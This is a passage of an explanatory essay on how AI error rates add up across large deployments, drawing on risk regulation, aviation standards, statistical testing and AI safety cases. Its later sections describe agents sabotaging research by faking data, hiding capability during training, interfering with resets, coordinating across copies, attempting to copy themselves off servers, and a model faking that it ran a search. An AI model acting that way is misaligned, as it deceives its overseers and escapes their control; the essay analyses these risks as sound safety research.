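| Takes over 600 million | 400 million | 600 million | 1,000 |
| Adds 3 billion new ones | 1 billion | 3 billion | 4,000 |
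| Takes over 600 million and adds 3 billion | 400 million | 3.6 billion | 4,000 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the AI system's prescriptions killed 600 people in a year, even if the system only took over existing work and no more people died than before. But if prescriptions become so cheap and convenient that people seek treatment for complaints they would once have ignored, 3,000 more people die every year.

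In the last row, the AI system writes six prescriptions for each one it takes over from a doctor. To keep deaths at 1,000, it would need an error rate of one in six million, which is one-sixth of the doctors' rate. In general, a system that makes k decisions for each human decision it replaces must have 1/k of the human error rate to keep the total harm unchanged.

The new prescriptions also help people, so the extra deaths have to be weighed against that benefit. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in its cost-benefit analyses. At that value, one death per million prescriptions amounts to £1 of harm per prescription. Suppose the original prescriptions were worth £10 each and the new ones, mostly for minor complaints, only 80p. The new ones would then do £3 billion of harm and only £2.4 billion of good, even though all four billion prescriptions together would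 do £12.4 billion of good and £4 billion of harm.

The ratio changes here because people presumably take their more serious complaints to a scarce doctor first. An average over all decisions can hide that the latest ones do more harm than good.

Even when AI only replaces human work, it can change what people should tolerate. HSE expects companies to keep a tolerable risk as low as reasonably practicable, and to review it as techniques improve. A country might put up with 1,000 deaths a year because retraining every doctor would be slow and expensive. If AI caused the same number and a company could prevent hundreds of them with one software update, the total would be much harder to excuse. The deaths might also come together, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. The replacement objection covers only the average number of deaths.

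### Small chances taken many times

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered it a mistake in moral mathematics to ignore a chance of harm because it is very small, such as one in ten million. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the example of an American who has one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans by an average of $10 each, that vote has an expected benefit of $20, which may well make it worth walking to the polling station.

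Parfit then imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Suppose each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With many reactors, it would not take long before "the one-in-a-million risk had been run a million times". For instance, 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each would run the risk a million times in ten days. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 63 percent.

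Parfit's rule is that people can usually ignore a tiny chance of harm, but not when it threatens a very large number of people or when they will take it a very large number of times, because the large number roughly cancels out the small chance. He had already used the example of a nuclear engineer in *Correspondence* (Parfit 1981), a letter to a philosophy journal, but only to discuss a small chance of killing a million people at once. His later book added repeated chances, which are what matter for an AI fleet.

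This is a good answer to a developer who rounds a tiny error rate down to zero, but it does not answer the constant-ratio objection. Parfit wants people to include tiny chances when they calculate expected benefit, and the objector has already done that. The reactor example doesn't answer the objection either, because a single reactor with 1,000 of those components would have a catastrophe about once every three years and would clearly not be worth building. Building 100 of them brings the first disaster sooner, but the amount of electricity produced per disaster is the same as with one.

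Parfit also thought it a mistake to ignore very small harms to very many people. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raised the same issue about people who suffered slight, allegedly imperceptible effects after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. Parfit admitted that his claim about small harms is more open to dispute, since one can plausibly deny that an imperceptible harm is a harm. The argument about AI errors mostly depends only on the claim about very small chances, which avoids this objection because a very small chance is clearly still a chance.

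### Permissible one at a time

Parfit's calculation weighs harms against benefits, but absolutist moral theories forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the benefit. Uncertainty is awkward for these theories, because almost anything a person does has some chance of killing somebody. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that they can still give enough guidance if people ignore sufficiently small chances of breaking the rule.

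*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a problem with this solution. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The rule allows the shot if he is doing it on purpose, because then he isn't innocent, but forbids it if he has no idea what he is doing. Since nobody can be sure, an absolutist might allow the shot whenever the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold, say 5 percent.

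Suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group of ten, and each has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. The rule allows someone to shoot each skier if the two decisions are judged separately. But if the chances are independent, shooting both carries a 7.8 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the threshold, so the rule forbids shooting both.

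Small risks add up in the same way across a fleet, but on a far larger scale. If the threshold for causing a harmful error is one in 1,000, a single decision with a one-in-ten-million risk is well below it, but about 10,000 such decisions together reach it. The hypothetical fleet makes that many in nine seconds.

One reply is that this is a reason to give up thresholds rather than fleets. Jackson and Smith were arguing against absolutists, and someone who simply weighs the ten lives against the risk doesn't face their puzzle. But weighing them this way brings back the constant-ratio objection.

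An absolutist could instead apply the threshold to the whole plan. One of Parfit's cases supports this. A torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. One obvious explanation of why the torturer acts wrongly is the total effect of everything he does. A company that launches a fleet likewise makes one choice that covers all its copies' decisions, whereas half a million doctors each choose separately to practise.

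Judging the launch as a whole seems right, but it doesn't give absolutists a usable limit. The invented worker would also exceed the one-in-1,000 threshold after only ten weeks in the job, and would have a 16 percent chance of causing a harmful error over a career. Any threshold that permits the career but forbids the fleet must therefore be above 16 percent. It would be strange for a theory that strictly forbids harming innocent people to allow that much risk and then set the limit slightly higher. Jackson and Smith's case shows that decisions can each be acceptable without being acceptable together, but it doesn't establish where the limit on the total should be.

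### When growth makes the balance worse

The constant-ratio objection relies on averaging gains and losses over many decisions, which fails if the first loss prevents any later gains. Suppose one decision in ten million destroys the service and all its future benefits. On average, the fleet makes ten million decisions before that happens. If each is worth 10 cents, the expected benefit levels off near $1 million as the planned run gets longer, while the chance of disaster keeps rising towards certainty.

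This condition holds only if the harm is irreparable for the whole group weighing gains against losses. A single death is a catastrophe in the sense used so far, because nobody can repair it, yet societies keep their roads and hospitals open despite fatal mistakes. A disaster that ruins a city or a food supply is different, because the city can't average that loss against many better outcomes.

The condition also requires people to limit the total chance of disaster instead of looking only at expected benefit. Someone who counts only expected benefit can assign enormous harm to the disaster, multiply it by a tiny probability, and may still find the fleet worth running. HSE notes that cost-benefit criteria set no upper limit on risk, and believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely. That is a value judgement, and rejecting it isn't a mathematical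 error.

The balance can also get worse when the capacity to repair harm is limited. Suppose an appeals office can correct 10,000 wrong benefit decisions a year, and a wrong decision costs the claimant £100 if the office corrects it and £5,000 if it doesn't. While officials make 6,000 errors a year, the cost is £600,000. If a fleet with the same error rate makes enough extra decisions to bring the errors to 40,000 a year, the office corrects 10,000 and leaves 30,000, at a cost of £151 million. The cost of the errors has then grown about 250-fold from a less than sevenfold increase in decisions.

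This happens only if the capacity grows more slowly than the fleet. If the fleet saves a lot of money, the government could spend some of it on more appeals staff, and AI might help them work faster. But training judges or surgeons takes years, however much money is available.

To tell which decisions are new, somebody has to know what people would have done without the AI system, which is often hard to find out. New decisions don't always make the total harm intolerable, because a decision can be worth far more than the risk it brings, as with a prescription for someone who could never afford a doctor. The harm is intolerable only if the new decisions do more harm than they are worth or meet one of the other conditions.

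Still, regulators have a practical reason to be stricter about new exposure. HSE points out that refusing permission for new homes near a chemical plant costs relatively little compared with requiring changes to existing homes that face similar risks. Preventing the launch of an AI service is presumably also cheaper than withdrawing it after millions of people rely on it.

The last condition is that the people harmed are not the people who benefit. A patient who takes a prescription usually accepts a small risk for their own sake, and that trade-off stays the same however many other patients take the drug. But when software checks welfare claims for fraud, taxpayers get most of the savings and honest claimants face the false accusations. The total benefit can exceed the total harm even though those claimants only lose.

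This objection applies only if the winners don't or can't compensate the losers. It also applies to a small system, since one unfair decision is still unfair. Growth makes the unfairness worse mainly when the extra risk keeps falling on the same people.

### More flights and fewer crashes

According to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), American commercial flights had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. That rate had barely changed for two decades, but air traffic was growing quickly, so an unchanged rate would mean more crashes. Boeing projected that unless the worldwide accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015.

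The commission recommended cutting the rate of fatal accidents by a factor of five within ten years. In *Aviation Safety* (2000), GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, calculated that at the old rate, fatal commercial accidents in the United States would rise from an average of six a year in the mid-1990s to nine in 2007. Keeping the number at six would have required cutting the rate by a third. The recommended 80 percent cut would bring it down to about two, far more than was needed to prevent the rise.

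This is fairly good evidence for premise 4. At an unchanged crash rate, the extra flights would have taken more passengers where they wanted to go, with as many safe trips per crash as before. The commission still didn't accept more crashes in exchange for more trips.

But it didn't propose fewer flights, either. It wanted a thriving airline industry, and experts at NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were confident that the accident rate could be cut fivefold. If the experts had thought the rate couldn't fall, Americans would probably have kept flying and put up with nine fatal accidents a year. The episode shows that officials demand a lower error rate as exposure grows, at least when they can get one, but it's weaker evidence that they would have found the larger total intolerable. By 2007, fatal crashes had fallen by 65 percent in a decade (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2007),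 a large improvement but short of the target.

For private flying and other general aviation, officials set a target for the number of accidents instead of the rate. They aimed to limit fatal accidents to 350 in 2007, compared with the 484 that GAO projected if the rate stayed the same. Such a target becomes stricter as people fly more. It can still be too easy to meet, and GAO criticized this one because there had already been only 354 fatal accidents in 1999.

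### One in a billion flight hours

FAA rules require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the entire operational life of all airplanes of that type. It also sets a numerical threshold, an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

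The verbal definition takes exposure into account, because a failure has to be rarer if the manufacturer builds more airplanes, but the number is fixed and came from rough estimates. When British officials certified the supersonic airliner Concorde, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from faults in aircraft systems. They therefore allowed one such accident per ten million hours. It was impractical to check that all hazards combined met this limit, so they assumed there were no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

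With a large enough fleet, a failure can meet one definition and not the other. If a manufacturer built 10,000 airplanes of one type and each flew for 60,000 hours, a failure with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour would have a 45 percent chance of happening at least once. The FAA does not rely on the number alone. A design that meets it can still fall short if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and no single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe. The agency also says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

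The one-in-a-billion figure would be a poor standard for AI unless it were adjusted for exposure, because a rate that produces a tolerable total in aviation could produce an intolerable one in an industry that runs for many more hours. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents run for 720,000 hours a day, about 15 times the daily flying hours of American commercial aircraft in 1999. If a fleet that size had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per agent-hour, it would have a catastrophe about every two weeks. This is not a forecast, because research and programming agents rarely do work that lives depend on.

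### Individual and societal risk

British safety regulation separates the danger to each person from the danger to society. Individual risk is one person's chance of death in a year. HSE suggests three approximate boundaries:

| Individual risk of death in a year | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a substantial group of workers should face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that others may impose on members of the public in society's wider interest |
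| 1 in 1 million | Low enough to be broadly acceptable |

Risks between the broadly acceptable level and the upper limit are tolerable if people benefit from them and companies keep them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE treats these numbers as guidelines, and most British industries are much safer than the upper limits. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* web page, updated in 2024, still describes this as the approach its inspectors use.

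Whether a larger fleet breaks an individual limit depends on whether the extra decisions concern the same people or new ones. Suppose each decision has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing the person it concerns. If the fleet makes ten decisions a year about each person, each person's annual risk is one in a million. If it then serves ten times as many people at the same rate, nobody's risk changes. If it instead makes 1,000 decisions a year about each of the same people, their risk rises to 1 in 10,000, the upper limit for the public. The average risk can also be low while one group faces most of the danger, such as patients with a rare condition that the system handles badly.

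Small individual risks can add up to a large total. A service that exposed 60 million people to a one-in-a-million annual risk of death would kill about 60 a year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recognizes that the total harm may be unacceptable even when the average person faces little danger, as public reactions to railway disasters show. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, yet gas accidents still worried the public, especially when landlords had skipped simple safety checks to save money.

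Whether the public finds harm intolerable depends only partly on the total. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies running certain adventure activities, although such deaths had been rare. People expected a very high standard of care from anyone in charge of children. A few harms from an AI system could cause similar anger if the victims were vulnerable or the developer had been careless.

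Societal risk also covers accidents that kill many people at once. HSE proposes treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years. An accident with exactly 50 deaths at that frequency would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Among 1,000 workers who each face the upper limit for individual risk, an average of one would die each year. Measured by average deaths a year, HSE's limit is therefore about 100 times stricter for the single accident than for the workers' separate deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, likewise uses separate diagrams for individual and societal risk.

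The limit for large accidents would apply to a fleet whose copies can all fail together. It would not cover 50 separate errors that each kill one person, even though the death toll is the same as in a single accident that kills 50.

The limit also applies to one industrial activity at a time. A country with 5,000 sites exactly at the limit could expect about one accident a year with 50 or more deaths, even if every site complied. HSE counts all the chemical units that one company controls at one location as a single activity, and does the same for an entire pipeline. A regulator who adapted this rule to AI would have to decide whether to count each copy, each customer's service or the whole fleet as one activity. The choice could change the permitted risk by a factor of thousands. The whole fleet seems the right unit when one fault can affect every copy, but separate limits may be appropriate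 for services that run different models.

### Predictable losses

One advantage of large numbers is that they can make the total harm easier to predict. The hypothetical worker will probably cause no harmful errors in a career, but may cause one that bankrupts the employer. The fleet causes about 3,650 a year, and if errors are independent, the number will fall between about 3,530 and 3,770 in 95 percent of years. At $100,000 per error, the operator can expect to pay about $365 million a year, which it can cover by charging one cent per decision. The operator could also buy insurance at a fairly steady price, and every victim could receive compensation without suing someone who has no money.

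This is a strong reply to premise 4 for harms that money can compensate for. A large total harm that somebody has planned and paid for may be easier to bear than a small one that falls at random on people who can't afford it. The fee also partly addresses the complaint that the winners and losers are different people, since it moves some of the winners' gains to the losers.

Money can't bring back a patient, however, and it doesn't create surgeons or judges when they are scarce. A predictable number of deaths may even be harder to defend, because the operator knows in advance roughly how many people the service will kill each year.

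The prediction also depends on errors being independent. The FAA warns engineers that failures they assume to be independent may not be, and asks them to look for shared causes such as design mistakes, fires or poor maintenance. Suppose the fleet's errors came in groups of 1,000, with the same average of 3,650 a year. About one year in 40 would have no errors, while about one in 30 would have 8,000 or more, costing at least $800 million. An insurer would want far larger reserves for that fleet, and might refuse to cover it if a single faulty update could affect every customer at once.

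## Showing that an error rate is low enough, and correcting errors in time

A developer can answer the argument about scale by showing that the rate of harmful errors is low enough for the number of decisions the system will make. If that isn't possible, the developer may only need to show that people will notice and correct errors before too much harm builds up. Showing through testing that catastrophic errors are rare enough usually takes more trials than the deployment will contain. Correction is more promising, as long as no single error does too much damage.

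### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a system n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. A rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

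Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure, or about 4.7 billion trials in total if one failure occurs. A system that meets this standard may still not pass the test. If its true rate is exactly one in a billion, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing three billion trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 28 billion.

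If a developer will accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over n decisions, p can be at most 0.01/n. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300n trials without an error, so the test has to be 300 times as large as the deployment. If the acceptable chance is 0.1 percent, the test has to be 3,000 times as large.

Testing is much easier when the harm can be repaired. If the operator of the invented fleet can accept ten harmful errors among its 100 million decisions a day, 30 million trials without a harmful error are enough, and the fleet makes that many decisions in about seven hours. Measuring a rate precisely takes longer than showing that it is below a limit, because the tester has to wait for failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million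 trials, which would contain about 100 failures.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagined a company that considers one crash caused by its self-driving car bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. They pointed out that the company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles, which might cost too much. To be 95 percent confident that such crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, it would need 300 million miles without one. To show with the same confidence that the car is involved in fewer deaths than the American average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, it would need 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's taxis have now driven slightly further than that, but they did so while deployed on public roads, and such a test is supposed to come before deployment. Waymo also changed the software along the way,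 and strictly speaking a clean record is evidence only about the version that was driving at the time.

### Replaying real conversations

Chatbots are far cheaper to test than cars, so running enough trials is less of an obstacle. The trials still have to resemble real use, and somebody has to recognize the failures.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to see how well the simulation had predicted the model's behaviour.

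One reason to do this is that models can often recognize a test and may behave differently in one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecast got the direction right 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies,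 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, so a tenfold safety margin would have been too small. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the test software and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

Even a perfect simulation would be limited by its size. The researchers expected to detect any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least three of every 100,000 replies, which is the limit the rule of three gives for 100,000 trials without a failure. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, a misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 78,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs in one of every ten million. The chance of it appearing is a little under 10 percent.

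### Searching for failures

Most trials in random testing use situations that the system handles easily. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the hard ones. A well-trained agent fails too rarely for its failures to reveal a pattern, so the researchers used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. They trained a model on these records to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. Then they drew a batch of starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one predicted to be most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

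They tried the method on an agent that drove a simulated car and another that kept a simulated human body standing. Random testing typically took 1,000 attempts to find a crash and 110,000 to find a fall. The guided search took about 5 attempts to find a crash and 33 to find a fall. Random testing could easily have missed the falls, since the standing agent was trained for only 300,000 attempts.

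When a tester deliberately picks unusual situations, finding a failure doesn't show how often it will happen in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting the results. If a tester picks one kind of situation 1,000 times as often as it comes up in real use, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weights keep the estimate right on average, but the method saves trials only if the tester has some idea where the failures are. If the finished agent fails in ways that earlier versions never did, a search based on those versions will probably miss the new failures.

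Researchers now use importance sampling on language models. Angell and colleagues draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which often gives harmful ones, and weight each answer by how likely the ordinary model is to give it, relative to the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they can estimate a chance of a harmful answer of around one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the ordinary model would include no harmful answers about 95 percent of the time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also applies importance sampling to failures that come from randomness in a model's output.

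Kim and colleagues looked for errors that AI models make on school maths problems, changing the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. In one problem, 82 percent of the errors made by the model gpt-oss-20b involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. By learning which values led to errors and testing those more often, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate the error rate with the same precision. The rates they measured well were closer to one error in 1,000 or 10,000 than to the one in 100,000 that "five nines" (99.999 percent accuracy) allows. They left out combinations of model and problem where errors were too rare to find within their budget, and the error rates of those combinations are the closest to what a large fleet would need.

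These methods also require a choice about which inputs to count. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that bring the model closest to a failure, generate similar prompts and repeat. If one prompt in ten is kept in each of six rounds, the estimated chance of failure is one in a million. The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models, and it can work with as few as 200 runs. But a mathematical procedure builds the prompts from word fragments, so they don't read like prompts people would write. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often a failure happens in deployment.

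### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each test query, they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, which may be tiny but nonzero. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend that line to forecast the worst query's score in a much larger deployment.

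With invented numbers, the forecast might look like this:

| Queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but a deployment of a million queries would include one that gets a harmful answer about a third of the time.

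Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on queries about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across tests of different sizes, the average miss was about a factor of 50. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, which is dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is.

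The deployments in these checks were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but they had no practical way to check. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, forecasting the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One possible reason is that a small test may not include the worst kind of prompt. A better forecasting formula can't fix this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

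Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", make the forecast, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They let the training lower a risk score but not raise one, so the model can't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple grid world with rare traps. Both are toy problems, though, and the method presumably helps only with rare inputs that appear somewhere in the training data.

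### Several checks instead of one

Another way to avoid billions of trials is to make sure that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues give the example of brake cables that snap too rarely for testing to reveal the problem, but often enough that some will snap once many cars are on the road. A designer can fit independent brakes to each wheel, so that the driver can still stop when one fails.

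Suppose an AI agent makes a dangerous mistake in one decision in 1,000, and two monitors each miss one dangerous mistake in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a mistake gets past both monitors once in a billion decisions. A developer can test each of these three error rates with about 3,000 failure-free trials, or 9,000 altogether, instead of the three billion needed to test the whole system directly.

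The calculation fails if the agent and the monitors share a weakness, and a small test would probably reveal only common weaknesses. Suppose one decision in a million is a kind that the agent and both monitors all get wrong. The rate of harm is then about 1,000 times higher than calculated, and 9,000 trials have less than a 1 percent chance of including such a decision. Directly testing whether joint failures are as rare as one in a billion again takes three billion trials.

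Kim and colleagues' results on maths problems are a reason to take this seriously. When they had a model answer each problem several times and took the majority answer, the remaining errors were even more concentrated on particular problems, because voting removed random slips but left the mistakes the model made repeatedly.

### When no single decision matters much

If a developer can't show in advance that errors are rare enough, correcting them during deployment may still keep the total harm down. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on this approach in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They use the AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea of a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. The developer can then correct errors by continuing to train the system while it works.

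The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. If the training rewards exactly the right behaviour, the total loss over T decisions is at most about ρk√T, ignoring constants.

For example, let ρ be $1 and k be 1,000, so that at most $1,000 is at risk between updates. Over a billion decisions, the limit on the total loss is about $32 million, or three cents per decision. With 100 times as many decisions, the limit is only ten times higher, and the average falls to about a third of a cent. Harm can therefore grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The formula np doesn't account for this because it uses a fixed p.

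However, no developer can reward exactly the right behaviour. Buhl and colleagues note that an imperfect training process adds a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of decisions that the system still gets wrong after training. This term is np again, multiplied by the maximum cost of an error. If ε′ is 1 in 1,000, it adds $1 million over a billion decisions and $100 million over 100 billion. Beyond a trillion decisions, it is larger than the first term. Retraining removes the errors that the training process can recognize, but the number of other errors keeps growing in proportion to the number of decisions.

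Whether the stakes count as low also depends on what the loss is compared with. A health service might call its prescribing low-stakes because one fatal prescription is a tiny part of everything it does, even though retraining the AI can't undo the patient's death.

### Thirty bad actions in one run

Buhl and colleagues apply this idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they examine is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

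The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a judge, usually a model that imitates a human judge, decides who wins. If the debate works as intended, honesty is the best way to win. The developers continue the training during deployment, holding a debate about each of the agent's actions and updating the agent every k steps. A separate version of the model also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

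The next claims in the safety case are that the agent makes errors in at most a fraction ε of its actions, and that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions. The remaining question is whether the agent could take Z bad actions among the n actions of one run, before retraining or a reset stops it. Buhl and colleagues do not give values for these quantities. The results in the table are for an ε of 1 in 1,000 and a Z of 30, assuming that errors are independent.

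| Actions in one run (n) | Expected bad actions | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | about 1 in 4 million |
| 20,000 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 40,000 | 40 | 96% |

Doubling the run from 10,000 to 20,000 actions makes the agent nearly 90,000 times as likely to reach the sabotage threshold. Stopping or retraining the agent early therefore greatly reduces this risk, even if its error rate stays the same.

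Exposure still matters, but now the number of runs does too. With two runs a day of 10,000 actions each, the chance that at least one run in a year reaches 30 bad actions is about 1 in 5,500. If the company has 1,000 such datacentres, the chance that this happens in at least one of them is 17 percent.

Whether errors are independent matters even more. If they come in groups of 30, still averaging ten errors per run, the chance of 30 or more errors in a single run of 10,000 actions rises from 1 in 4 million to 28 percent. An honest agent could easily produce such a group by misreading one instruction and repeating the mistake. Buhl and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which an agent deliberately uses its remaining errors as steps in a plan. They rely on resets to keep runs from coordinating, but acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the resets, or that copies of the same model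 might coordinate without communicating.

They don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One reason is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent isn't holding back during training to avoid having certain behaviour rewarded. Another is that human judges make mistakes. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but if judges are consistently wrong about something, training will reward the agent for being wrong about it too.

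### Learning from a failed attempt

Clymer and colleagues reject 1 − (1 − p)^n as a model of the risk from many separate AI systems, partly because it assumes that people would change nothing after a failed attempt at catastrophe. If a developer catches one AI system trying to copy itself off the company's servers, the developer will probably watch all similar systems more closely or shut them down.

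They work through the strictest response, in which the developer withdraws every system after catching the first serious attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts come one at a time and are independent, the chance of this, once attempts begin, is

chance of success / (chance of success + chance of being caught)

Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 90 percent chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The formula gives a risk of about 1.1 percent, however many attempts the fleet would have made. If the developer did not respond to caught attempts, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. With the response, the risk does not depend on the number of copies, which gives the developer a strong answer to the argument about scale.

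It depends on attempts coming one at a time, though. If 50 copies make an attempt before anyone can react, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39 percent. Clymer and colleagues point out that an AI system may also learn from an unnoticed attempt, making the next one more likely to succeed. They suggest giving systems several practice attempts in tests before measuring their chance of success.

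They were writing about deliberate attempts, but much the same reasoning applies to honest mistakes. If an agent tries to delete a customer's only copy of a database and a safeguard blocks the command, the developer can fix the fault before another copy of the agent succeeds in deleting one. This works only if blocked commands usually indicate which errors might get through. Blocking many trivial errors may teach the developer nothing about a rare and serious one.

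### When correction comes too late

Some errors take a long time to notice. A patient may learn about a missed tumour years after an AI system misread the scan, and k has to include every scan the system reads in the meantime. If the invented fleet makes ten harmful errors a day and the fault takes three months to find and fix, the errors will harm about 900 people. Even after people notice an error, correcting it can take years, as it did with Robodebt.

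Forecasts might provide an earlier warning. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of a harmful answer during deployment, since it may rise before the model gives one. A developer could then estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. This requires a good measure of how close each decision came to causing harm, which is easier to get for harmful chatbot text than for a misdiagnosis.

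Retraining also doesn't help when even one harmful action is too many. Buhl and colleagues say their safety case fails in these high-stakes settings. They hope to extend it by having the agent propose several actions and checking them before it carries any out, so that errors are corrected before they cause harm. But some bad actions would still get through. If one proposed action in 1,000 is catastrophic and the check misses one in 1,000 of those, an agent that proposes and checks one action per decision will carry out about 1,000 catastrophic actions in a billion decisions.
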